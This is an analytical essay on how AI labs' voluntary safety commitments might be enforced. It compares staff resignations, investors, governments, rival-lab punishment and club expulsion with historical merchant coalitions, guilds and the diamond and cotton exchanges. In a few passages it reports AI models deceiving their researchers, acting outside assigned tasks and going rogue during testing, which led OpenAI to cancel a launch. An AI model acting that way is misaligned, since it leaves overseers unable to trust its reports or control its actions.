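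The best-known resignation so far is Jacob Coxon's. He announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, two senior researchers who were staying at Anthropic, publicly supported some of what he said. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

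Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the post had more than 115 million views by the following day. Coxon told her that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before he would have fully owned any of his shares in the company. He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would in future, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

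His resignation was therefore a protest against the race, not a penalty for a broken promise. Anthropic's managers could not have prevented it by keeping their existing promises more carefully, and a penalty deters a breach only if a company can avoid it by behaving well.

Staff may still have influenced what the labs promised next. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. According to Nolan, partly in response to such concerns, OpenAI and Anthropic then took steps to pause some training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. But OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon's post. Amodei published his essay calling for pacing four days after the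 post. The timing suggests that the resignation added to the pressure, although Amodei gave other reasons for the essay.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, where he had led transparency work on the safety team, became public in early October. He cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing and wrote that the company was not achieving the level of care he thought necessary (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models, though it may well have planned these steps before he left.

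SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that both companies had lost prominent staff over safety in earlier years. The resignations embarrass the labs, but it is much harder to tell whether they slow a lab's work or make it hire less capable people. A resignation may make the next breach easier, because the lab has lost someone who would have objected to it.

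Pay also discourages employees from leaving. An employee with unvested shares has something valuable to lose by resigning, much as the firm in Klein and Leffler's model has a valuable income to lose by cheating. Mills notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. If employees wait that long, resignation would be a slow response to a breach.

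A lab can also use its power over staff to limit what outsiders learn. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said his managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job.

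The public evidence does not settle who is right. But the researchers feared that the dismissals, and what OpenAI said about them, had already made colleagues less willing to speak openly. If so, evaluators will learn less from the staff they interview, even if OpenAI had sound reasons for the dismissals. The Future of Life Institute makes a similar criticism of Meta. Meta's whistleblowing policy looks reasonable as written, but the company also enforces a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops a person from criticising it.

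### Investors

Investors could impose the largest penalty. Economists' standard way of measuring it is to compare a company's share price in the days around bad news with the movement of the whole market. This is hardly possible for Midas's four cases, because only Google's parent company, Alphabet, had publicly traded shares at the time. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so a dispute about one mode of one model would probably have no visible effect on its share price. Nolan reports that Anthropic did not file to list its shares until June 2026.

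Valuations of private companies are a cruder guide to how investors react. Gallagher, writing after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, puts OpenAI's at $730 billion. By late September the company was reportedly seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Its models had improved a great deal in the meantime, so investors may still have penalized it for the dispute, but not by enough to stand out.

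Investors may also favour some breaches. A shareholder who cares only about returns will want a lab to keep a promise if breaking it would drive customers away or bring a lawsuit, but will otherwise want it to release the model, even if that breaks the promise. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that investors and suppliers of computing power, who pay for training runs costing billions of dollars, will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. On that view, a lab that relies on outside money has to maximise profit even if its founders would prefer not to.

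### Governments

A government that fines or sues a lab acts as a third-party enforcer. But when it buys AI, it can punish a lab as any other customer can, by taking its business elsewhere.

In the clearest case of a lost contract, the lab lost it by keeping a restriction. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and forfeited the contract. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses, and they now seek defence work. The Pentagon dispute shows that an important customer may want a lab to loosen its rules, and that the lab can lose business by refusing. It does not suggest that the Pentagon would punish a lab for careful testing, because the dispute was about limits on how customers could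 use a model.

Governments might also favour labs with a good record when awarding contracts. This would deter breaches only if officials could agree on which labs had been careful, and the four disputed cases show how difficult that can be.

### Where keeping a promise suits the lab

If outsiders seldom punish a breach, labs can be expected to keep mainly the promises that also benefit them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best data for testing this. It divides the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applies them to all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company earned a point if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations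 of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent.

A company with a low score may still have kept its word. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could honor the other seven privately and score zero on them. The scores therefore measure what companies chose to disclose, which is also the information that customers and investors have.

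| Promised act | Companies with public evidence | What a company might gain by publicising it |
|---|---|---|
| Report what its model can do | 16 of 16 | Free advertising |
| Report uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 of 16 | Less blame when a user ignores the advice |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 of 16 | Some goodwill |
| Test the model for every risk on the White House list | 2 of 16 | Some goodwill, but the results may be embarrassing |
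| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 | Some goodwill with officials |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 of 16 | Little, and the details may help a thief |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 | Some goodwill |

The last column is a judgement, but Wang and colleagues also attribute the perfect score for reporting capabilities to market forces. OpenAI, the best performer overall, scored zero for reporting its model's limitations.

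The commitment to secure model weights had the lowest average score, at 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and none scored full marks. These scores are probably still consistent with companies acting in their own interest. Stolen weights would hurt the company that owned them, but good security benefits a company whether or not it tells anyone, and describing that security in public could help an attacker. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published evidence for two of the three indicators, so the need for secrecy does not fully excuse the others.

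Two results fit the idea less well. Companies gain from publicising rewards for people who report flaws in their systems, because more people will then look for flaws, yet half of the companies scored zero on this commitment. The eight companies whose models produce sound or images averaged 84 per cent on labelling this material so that people can recognise it as AI-generated, although most of the benefit goes to the public. Six of the eight sit on the steering committee of an industry body that sets a common technical standard for these labels. This standard may have made the commitment easier to keep and failures easier to notice.

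The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 per cent. The first group's two extra months can hardly explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments matched the first group's existing business practices more closely. If so, some companies mostly promised what they were already doing, and their high scores are weak evidence that the promise changed anything.

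The six July signatories that later belonged to the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, while the seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, so signing early did not guarantee a good record. The six are also among the largest developers, so it is impossible to tell from these scores whether membership, size or something else explains the gap.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to drop a model launch is better evidence that a lab will give up sales for safety. The company confirmed that it had dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests raised concerns about whether the model would stay within authorised limits and accurately report its actions (Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, 2026). The model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and to act outside its assigned tasks. It was expected to be a major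 improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had a new model to sell. It was also under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack. Above all, paying customers would have noticed the faults and objected to them, because they don't want to delegate work to an agent that lies about what it has done. Klein and Leffler's reasoning applies well to this kind of case.

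Reputation with customers is poorly suited to enforcing a promise to slow development. A lab that slows down offers its customers a weaker model than it could have built, so it can lose customers to faster rivals by keeping its promise.

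## Punishment by the whole group

Rival labs have more reason than customers to punish a lab that breaks a promise to slow down, because they lose business to it. But a single rival may not be able to hurt the offender much. Multilateral punishment, in which a whole group penalises an offender, including members it did not harm, can hurt it far more.

### Why a group deters more than a victim

Suppose a trader works for 20 merchants and earns 1 a year from each. He can cheat any one of them for an extra 12. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, one merchant's future business is worth 9 to him, so he will cheat if the victim is the only merchant who would stop dealing with him. If a second merchant would also stop, he stands to lose 18 and stays honest. If all 20 would stop, he stands to lose 180.

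This advantage disappears if he can cheat everyone at once, because he would then gain 240 and the merchants could still take only 180 from him. A lab that secretly breaks a pacing agreement is in much the same position, since it cheats all its rivals at once. Its rivals can drop their own restraint, but the earlier calculations already include that penalty. To deter the lab more strongly, they would have to withhold something else it values.

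For a group to punish a breach, members who were not the victims must also learn of it, agree that it was a breach, and have some reason to act. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation with very little shared information. In one example, players keep changing partners and know only what has happened to them personally. A player who is cheated starts cheating everyone else, those partners do the same, and the cheating spreads until it reaches the original cheat. Fear of starting this keeps everyone honest, but if it does start, most of the people who suffer have done nothing wrong.

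In Kandori's other main result, each player carries a label of good or bad standing, which changes by a known rule, and a stranger needs to see only the label. The law merchant's list of unpaid judgments worked this way. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* associates exclusion with small groups whose members can observe one another accurately, and contagion with large groups where information is limited. Frontier labs are few enough for exclusion to be practical, provided someone can tell them which lab broke its word.

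### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from the Muslim lands of the western Mediterranean. In the eleventh century they traded from Spain to Constantinople. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) could avoid a voyage by sending goods to an agent in Palermo, who sold them and sent back the proceeds. But the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

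In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economic historian Avner Greif argued that the traders solved this problem by forming a coalition. Members hired only other members as agents, and none would hire an agent who had cheated any of them. They did not punish an agent for cheating a known cheat.

Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, used a game-theoretic model to examine how this worked. A simplified version shows why a merchant would refuse to hire an agent who had cheated somebody else:

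1. An agent earns a wage, W, in each year he works and nothing otherwise. He can cheat once for a gain of α.
2. Each year there is a chance, q, that he loses his post through no fault of his own, perhaps because the merchant goes bankrupt. An honest agent then finds another post at once. A known cheat never does.
3. An honest agent's career is worth W / (1 − d), so he stays honest if W ≥ (1 − d)α.
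4. A known cheat who somehow gets one more post will never work again after it ends. The post is worth only W / (1 − d(1 − q)) to him, so he stays honest only if W ≥ (1 − d(1 − q))α.

If d is 0.9, α is 10 and q is 20 per cent, an honest agent needs a wage of 1 and a known cheat needs 2.8. A merchant saves money by shunning the cheat, so nobody has to press him to join in. But this works only if he expects the other merchants to shun the cheat too. If cheats could easily find work, they would need no higher wage than anyone else, and an uninjured merchant would have no reason to refuse them. A merchant might also keep a cheat he already employed if replacing him cost too much.

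Greif's evidence comes from the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom in a Fustat synagogue for discarded papers that might contain the name of God. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents concerning known traders. Most are letters between merchants and agents, and 26 are court documents, according to *The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012).

Three of the cases in the letters show how the traders treated suspected cheats and how far an agent might go to avoid suspicion:

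- **Abūn ben Sadaqa**, of Jerusalem, faced an accusation that he had embezzled a Maghribi's money. He complained that a former business associate was ashamed to receive his letters, and that nobody in the region would go into business with him. The historian Jessica Goldberg concluded that he cleared his name but had little success in maintaining or widening his network. Some traders may therefore have gone on shunning a man who was innocent.
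- **Yaḥyā ben Mūsā**, in Tunisia, faced an accusation around 1040 that he had kept the proceeds of a sale. He wrote that people became hostile, and that those who owed him money conspired to keep it from him.
- **Khallūf ben Mūsā**, of Palermo, sold another merchant's pepper cheaply and later got a better price for his own. He shared the gain, although Greif finds that he had no legal duty to do so and was already planning to do less business with the man.

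### Whether the courts did the work

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) rejected the idea of a coalition altogether. They pointed out that the traders registered partnerships in court and took disputes to both Jewish and Muslim judges, and that Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. The traders also did business with outsiders, whom a Maghribi coalition could not have disciplined. One merchant sold flax through "a whole army of Jewish and Muslim agents".

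They also doubted that news travelled fast or accurately enough. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Accused agents often denied the charges. A merchant might also profit from a false accusation if the agent could regain his standing by paying compensation.

Edwards and Ogilvie had softened their claim about the courts by the time the *Economic History Review* published their article in 2012. They argued that the traders combined informal sanctions with legal enforcement, much as European merchants did, and that no one could tell from the surviving documents how much the courts mattered.

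Greif replied that year that he had never denied that the traders used courts. He said the question was whether a court could stop a distant agent from cheating once he had the goods. The secondary works his critics cited for lawsuits between merchants and agents altogether contained only four in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. The "court" where people had spoken against Abūn was a *majlis* in the original text, a word for any hall or courtyard where people gathered.

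The rarity of lawsuits or boycotts cannot settle the matter, because either will be rare if it deters cheating well. The case against Yaḥyā suggests that courts and boycotts worked together. His accuser had appealed to a court several times without success. He then asked the court to repeat his claim, and threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yaḥyā had done. Greif accepts that courts helped by making misconduct public.

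The letters are fairly good evidence that merchants cared how an agent had treated other people, but much weaker evidence that a closed group reliably shunned every cheat. Bernstein suggests in *Revisiting the Maghribi Traders (again)* that social network analysis can also explain the behaviour Greif described, and this explanation may be easier to reconcile with trade outside the group. The traders could also ask a judge to settle a debt or an account, whereas labs have no court to turn to if a rival breaks a promise about pacing.

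### Embargoes and the members who break them

Maghribi merchants saved money by refusing to hire a cheat, but joining an embargo usually loses a merchant money. Each merchant therefore has a reason to keep trading with the offender and leave the punishment to others. Economists call this second-order free-riding.

Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast modelled the problem in 1994 for medieval merchants who traded in foreign towns. A town's ruler promised to protect them in return for a toll, but could save money by leaving some of them unprotected. A later version of the model, in the book chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, compares outcomes when merchants are more or less organised.

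Suppose trade is worth 100 a year with the most profitable number of merchants. The town collects 10 in tolls, spends 5 on protection and keeps 5. The town's yearly discount factor is 0.9.

- **Only the victims leave.** At the most profitable level of trade, a few merchants more or less make almost no difference to the total. The town can neglect a few, save the cost of protecting them and lose almost nothing when they stay away. Even if each victim persuades several friends to leave, the town will hardly miss them.
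- **A guild calls everyone away.** The town now stands to lose all its future profit, worth 45, to save at most 5. It protects everyone.
- **The guild calls everyone away but cannot make them obey.** As merchants leave, each one who stays becomes more valuable to the town. The town can offer the remaining merchants good terms, and they can trust the offer because the town would now miss them. If the value of trade follows a simple curve (100x(2 − x), where x is the number of merchants as a share of the best number), only about 6 per cent of merchants stay away. The town loses 0.16 in total. It could save more than that by leaving one merchant in twenty unprotected for a year.

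Bruges treated its foreign merchants much as the model predicts. In 1280 German merchants and most other foreigners moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg because of repeated abuses. After two years Bruges agreed to better terms. It then respected the rights of other foreign merchants, including the well-organised Italians and Spaniards, but ignored its agreement with the Germans. The Germans' office in Bruges could give orders to merchants in the city but had no power over those at home, who might break an embargo.

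The German towns learned to discipline one another. When Bremen refused to join an embargo of Norway in 1284, the other towns shut its merchants out of every German trading office abroad. In 1307 the Germans left Bruges on their own, and by 1309 the city had accepted their terms, which it then kept. Bruges tried to defeat another embargo in 1358 by offering privileges to Cologne, but Cologne refused them. The settlement of 1360 set out the merchants' privileges in enough detail to rule out one-sided interpretations.

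Guilds could also discipline members at home, where membership often brought exclusive trading rights that a disobedient merchant could lose. Under Flemish regulations of 1240, a merchant who defied the guild's decisions could no longer sell, lodge or eat with the others, and anyone who ignored this ban paid a fine of five shillings. The fine addressed second-order free-riding by penalizing merchants who failed to help punish an offender.

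von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute that guilds needed such discipline. They reformulate the guilds' strategies and find that a guild could support the most profitable level of trade if it could restrict its membership. The German towns evidently thought discipline was worth the trouble, though this does not prove that the embargoes would have failed without it.

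### Peer punishment in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) is an early treatment of second-order free-riding among AI developers. In its model, pairs of developers race for a large prize. Unsafe development is cheaper and, in the main example, one and a half times as fast, but an unsafe winner may lose everything in a disaster. Before the race, the two can agree to develop safely. If one breaks the agreement, the other can punish it by slowing it down, but this also slows the punisher.

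Players belong to a population of 100 and tend to copy those who do better. They can follow five strategies:

- Pledge, keep the pledge, and punish a partner who breaks it.
- Pledge and keep the pledge, but never punish. Han and colleagues call these players second-order free-riders.
- Pledge, then develop unsafely.
- Refuse to pledge, and develop unsafely.
- Refuse to pledge, but develop safely anyway.

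Players who follow either of the first two strategies develop unsafely if their partner will not pledge.

With these speeds, players left to themselves choose unsafe development if the risk of disaster is below about 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, the group would do better if everyone developed safely. When players can pledge and punish, punishers become the most common type in the lower part of this range. At higher risks, most players develop safely without pledging. Below 33 per cent, most refuse to pledge and openly develop unsafely.

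Han and colleagues count that last result as a success. If players punish all unsafe development, whether or not anyone has promised to avoid it, they also suppress risk-taking that would have made the group better off. But the group's payoff counts only what the developers gain or lose. In this model, a disaster wipes out the risk-taker's winnings but does not harm the public, so a 30 per cent risk can look worth taking.

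The players' speeds help explain when punishment works. A safe player moves at 1 and an unsafe one at 1.5. When punishment is efficient, the punisher slows to 0.7 and the cheat to 0.5, so the punisher moves ahead and free-riding has no worthwhile benefit. If punishing slows the punisher by a full unit, the punisher stops while the cheat continues at 0.5, and some cheats survive in the population.

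No lab has an obvious way to cut a rival's speed by two thirds. In the model, the punisher is always the partner the cheat deceived, so the model does not show whether a third lab that wasn't harmed would join in. Some people will punish others even when they lose by it. Bowles and Gintis (2001), in *Social Capital and Community Governance*, describe a willingness to punish those who break a community's norms, which does not fit the usual assumption that people are self-interested. A lab's staff may share that willingness, but a board that answers to shareholders is more likely to consider what the lab would lose by punishing.

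### Penalties that start small

A group can reduce that burden by using mild penalties first. *Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, compares case studies of communities that shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water. Some had managed them for centuries and others had failed. The lasting systems used graduated sanctions, meaning penalties that depend on how serious an offence is and how often the person has offended. The initial penalties were often surprisingly low.

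In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half the money. In some Japanese villages, guards who caught people taking wood or fodder out of season could demand cash and sake from them. Serious offenders risked ostracism and eventually banishment. Because enforcers profited from their work, these arrangements also reduced second-order free-riding, in which people leave enforcement to others.

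Ostrom reasoned that even a committed member may break a rule by mistake or in an emergency. A small fine reminds the offender of the rule and shows everyone else that breaches are noticed, without driving away someone who would otherwise have complied. However, her cases are not a random sample, and a villager who grazed an extra cow did limited damage.

The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found a similar pattern among neighbours in rural Shasta County, in northern California. For *Order without Law* (1991), he interviewed ranchers, other landowners and local officials about disputes over stray cattle. An owner's legal liability depended on whether the county had declared the area "open" or "closed" range. Most neighbours paid little attention to the difference and expected owners to take responsibility for their animals everywhere.

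Someone who found a stray animal usually telephoned the owner and put up with minor damage, expecting a favour in return one day. If the owner kept letting cattle wander, neighbours complained about him to one another. A few went on to threaten or harm the animals, but lawsuits were rare.

But gossip had little effect on one large rancher who did not care what his neighbours thought, and some of them tried to get the county to change the legal rule. People also relied much more on insurers and lawyers when a car hit a cow on the highway, since the driver was often a stranger and the losses could be large. Labs in a dispute over a major release will meet again, as neighbours do, but the sums involved make their dispute more like a highway collision.

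Small penalties are useful when detection is noisy, as it is for pacing, because they do less harm to a lab that turns out to be innocent. They also require less of the labs that impose them. However, a reprimand will not deter a lab that expects to gain a lead of several months, so later penalties must be severe and the other labs must be willing to use them.

### What rival labs could withhold

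The table sets out four things that rivals might refuse an offender. The costs are judgements, not measurements.

| What rivals withhold | What the offender loses | What it costs the punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence, such as warnings about attackers or new ways around safeguards | Early notice of attacks | The offender's own warnings, and a greater chance that someone misuses its models |
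| Joint safety research | Rivals' findings and staff time | The offender's findings and staff time |
| Credits for free or discounted use of models or computing power | Cheap access, until it finds another supplier | Future sales, and possibly the value of an investment in the offender |
| Resumed restraint, meaning a return to pacing after the breach | The profits of joint restraint | Their own share of those profits, and more danger for everyone |

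Labs that do joint research are probably the closest match to the Maghribi traders. A lab that has broken one promise may be more likely to misuse confidential findings, so its rivals have their own reasons to stop sharing with it. They need little encouragement, especially if each expects the others to stop too.

Withholding threat intelligence from a lab that broke its safety promise is a poor penalty, though it seems easy for other labs to impose. The public would bear much of the harm if criminals exploited a weakness that other labs knew about, and the punished lab may be the one that most needs the warning.

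Refusing credits hurts a small lab more than a large one that owns its data centres. Anthropic refused service to its rival OpenAI in 2025, but it acted alone and over its own terms of service. Some companies that could punish a lab also have money at stake in it. Google and Amazon, for example, both supply computing power to Anthropic and have invested in it.

Refusing to resume restraint is the strongest of these penalties, but it restarts the race and can hurt the honest labs as much as the offender, so it makes sense only as a last resort.

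There are only a handful of frontier labs, so each can see whether the others are taking part in a penalty, and one refusal may be enough to make it fail. A lab therefore has less room to free-ride than a merchant had among hundreds. But an offender also needs to win over only one or two rivals, as Bruges tried to do with Cologne. If the offender is a leading lab, it could offer a weaker one access to its best model in return for continued cooperation.

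Following Ostrom's pattern, labs might first ask the offender for an explanation and a correction, then require it to pay for closer inspection. If it violated its commitments again, they could suspend joint research and credits. As a last step, they could expel it from the industry's shared body and return to racing. Antitrust law may forbid competitors to agree on some of these steps.

The labs would also need to decide in advance who judges a breach. In 1261, Flemish merchants from five towns agreed to boycott any English wool seller who cheated one of them and refused to make amends. They appointed one man in each town to judge grievances and persuade wrongdoers to put things right. Labs have no equivalent, and OpenAI's dispute with its critics over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how easily a lab can argue that it never broke the rule.

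## Exclusion from membership

Expelling a lab from an industry body is a milder step than going back to racing, because the remaining labs can keep their promises to one another. Expulsion deters a breach only if the lab gains more from belonging than from breaking the rules, and cannot get the same benefits elsewhere.

### What membership has to be worth

Let V be the extra profit a firm makes each year by belonging to a club, compared with what it would earn outside, and let G be its one-off gain from breaking the club's rules. Suppose the club expels it a year later and the firm needs R years to find a substitute. With a yearly discount factor of d, the threat works if:

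**G < dV(1 − dᴿ) / (1 − d)**

If V is 10, d is 0.9 and no substitute ever appears, an expelled firm loses 90. If it can join an equivalent club after two years, it loses only 17.1, so it would gain overall from a breach worth 20. The threat is weaker still if the firm doubts that members would vote to expel it. If it puts the chance at 50%, its expected losses in the two cases fall to 45 and about 8.6.

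V also includes the cost of obeying the rules. A lab expelled from a club that limits the pace of development no longer has to observe the limit. If the club's services are worth 2 a year to the lab and the limit costs it 5, V is −3 and the lab is better off outside. A club can enforce an expensive promise by exclusion only if it offers members something else worth more than the promise costs them.

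### The New York diamond dealers

*Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) applies much the same condition to diamond dealers, who often hand over stones and wait 30 or 60 days for the money, so they need some assurance that buyers will pay. In Bernstein's account, each dealer posts a "reputation bond" equal to the present value of the profit he would lose on future trade if he broke a contract, less any of that profit he could replace.

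Her main example is the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which had 2,000 members at the time and, in most years, a waiting list. About 80 per cent of the rough diamonds entering the United States passed through its members' hands. Members could also trade at any of the twenty diamond exchanges, or bourses, in a world federation. The De Beers cartel controlled 80 to 85 per cent of the world's rough diamonds and sold them to fewer than about 200 chosen dealers. Newcomers in other countries learned that their supplies depended on setting up bourses and accepting arbitration.

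The club enforced its members' contracts in stages:

1. On joining, a dealer agreed to bring any diamond dispute with another member to the club's arbitrators. The club could fine or expel a member who went to court instead.
2. The two sides first had to attempt conciliation, which settled at least four in five of the roughly 150 disputes a year.
3. If conciliation failed, arbitrators heard the case and ruled within ten days. They could add a fine to the damages. One dealer who had wrongly accused another of stealing a stone had to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to charity.
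4. The club kept the case secret if the loser paid promptly. If he had not paid after ten working days, it posted his picture and the decision in its rooms and informed every other bourse in the federation.
5. The board could suspend or expel him.

Secrecy gave the loser a reason to pay, because he could still save his reputation by paying. A body of AI labs could copy this by keeping a breach confidential while the offender corrected it. But the public has a stronger claim to know about a dangerous model than about an unpaid debt, so the confidential period would have to be very short.

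Family and religion added to what a dealer could lose. The club admitted members' sons and daughters on easier terms, so a dealer close to retirement probably still had reason to protect his family's reputation. Arbitrators could also take a defiant member to a rabbinical court, which could ban him from the Jewish community. That was a powerful threat to Orthodox dealers, though Bernstein thought such social ties were already becoming less important.

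The board suspended members more often than it expelled them. An expelled dealer may feel he has nothing left to lose and take the club to court.

Martin Rapaport stayed in business after the diamond dealers' club expelled him in the early 1980s. The club's stated reason was that he had insulted the trade in the press, but according to Bernstein its real objection was to his published list of diamond prices. He sued, the Federal Trade Commission investigated the club, and the club eventually took him back. His price list became widely used in the trade, and he later sat on the board of arbitrators. Bernstein argues that other dealers had no commercial reason to avoid him because he had not broken contracts or left debts unpaid. Labs face a similar difficulty if they expel a rival for an offence its customers do not mind.

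### How diamond membership lost value

The legal scholar Barak Richman returned to the diamond trade in his book *Stateless Commerce* (2017). As Credit Slips' *Commerce Without Law* (2017) summarises it, the trade flourished for generations largely without the state, although diamonds are easy to steal and hard to value, and dealers need credit to buy them. Richman thinks courts were never a real alternative, because anyone holding the goods can run off with them. Benham's review of the book quotes his view that courts can do "virtually nothing" to secure a promise to pay for diamonds later. Dealers therefore had good reason to maintain a private system that worked.

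That same year, however, Richman's *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (2017) described how diamond merchants had lost trust in one another and confidence in the trade's arbitration. Several changes had made membership in the old network less valuable. According to *A Review of the Political and Economic Forces Shaping Today's Diamond Industry*, De Beers's market share fell sharply after the early 1990s because of new mines and changes in its relations with Russian and Australian producers. Richman's *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation* adds that lower-paid workers in India displaced Western merchants, and that De Beers began bypassing dealers and selling directly to consumers.

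Credit became scarcer too. When prices crashed in the 1980s, dealers defaulted on bank loans and left the banks with about $1.5 billion of diamonds. Bernstein reports that banks were then more reluctant to lend to small dealers. *Diamond Dealers Cling to the Old Days* (Biesheuvel and Wild, 2017) reports that by 2017 more lenders were leaving the business because they no longer thought it worth the risk. A dealer who expects to lose his supplier or bank anyway has less future trade to protect, so he is more tempted to default now.

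It is hard to say how much each change contributed, but together they suggest that a club can lose its power to punish even if its rules stay the same. Frontier AI changes much faster than the diamond trade did, so a benefit that keeps labs in a club one year might be available from several other sources the next.

### The cotton exchanges

American cotton merchants built a similar system in the mid-1800s. Bernstein (2001) studied it in *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, using arbitration records, interviews and surveys. The ninety member firms of the Memphis Cotton Exchange typically handled about 75 per cent of the US cotton trade and 35 per cent of the world's. A merchant might agree a sale worth millions of dollars in a 30-second telephone call and not confirm it in writing for a week or more.

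The cotton trade's rules are mostly exact, which leaves an offender less room to argue that it never broke them. A mill that objects to the quality of its cotton, for instance, usually has ten business days from delivery to say so. Arbitrators apply the contract and the rules as written, and sometimes remark that the result is unfair. Between 1978 and 1991, the Memphis tribunal took 39 days on average to decide a case, and never more than 84.

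A merchant who ignores an award risks expulsion from the exchange. The exchange can also auction his membership to pay the debt, but a membership that once cost about $20,000 was worth only about $2,500 by 1997, so the main penalty is lost business. Three of the four regional merchants' associations can expel a member for defying another association's award, which makes it hard to start again elsewhere. Most foreign buyers refuse to deal with a merchant who is not a member in good standing.

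Bernstein asked thirteen textile mills whom they would buy from. Twelve would buy from a merchant who had never belonged to an association, though some would want more information first. If an association had expelled the merchant, six would refuse to deal with him, three probably would refuse, and two said it would depend on the reason. One mill called expulsion "usually a death blow". The sample is small, but the contrast suggests that the mills cared less about membership than about what they inferred about a merchant from his expulsion.

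The mills' own association did not expel members for ignoring awards. Bernstein suggests this was because a mill could make good profits without belonging, so expulsion would have had little force. A mill that refused to pay an award still suffered, because there were few mills and word spread quickly among merchants and bankers. It might have to pay more for cotton, or pay before delivery.

Merchants often accepted several late deliveries or payments before going to arbitration, since delays caused by bad weather can be hard to tell from those caused by bad faith. Bernstein also found that 54 per cent of the disputes between merchants and mills that reached arbitration from 1975 to 1996 were between parties who clearly did not expect to trade again, most often because one was insolvent, closing an office or changing owners. The threat of lost business is weakest in such cases, and it would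 be similarly weak against a lab that expects to win the AI race outright.

Cotton's system also came under strain. Cotton Grower's *Harmonization of Rules in International Cotton Trade* attributes a decline in respect for contracts and arbitration awards to the rapid growth of textile production in developing countries.

### Courts in reserve

Courts backed arbitration in both trades. New York courts treated the diamond club's arbitration agreement as binding, so a member who disliked the arbitrators' ruling could not retry the case before a judge. The winner of a diamond or cotton case could ask a court to enforce an unpaid award, though winners rarely needed to. Lawsuits were also rare between diamond dealers who belonged to no club and could not use its arbitration. Bernstein concluded that dealers stayed honest mainly because they feared for their reputations.

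In cotton, however, she thought reputation would not have been enough without damages. Cotton prices are volatile, so a merchant who has promised to deliver at last month's price may gain a great deal by selling to someone else. Arbitrators make him pay the difference between the contract price and the market price, which removes most of the gain. Damages therefore reduce G in the condition above, and the threat of lost trade has to outweigh only what remains. Labs have no comparable way to take back the profit from an early release, so membership would have to be worth more than all of that profit.

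Formal law also mattered more when a trader went bankrupt. Most members of the Southern Cotton Association traded on a handshake until 1987, then moved to written contracts as more mills failed. Some diamond dealers began putting consignments in writing because courts would otherwise treat stones held by a bankrupt dealer as that dealer's property.

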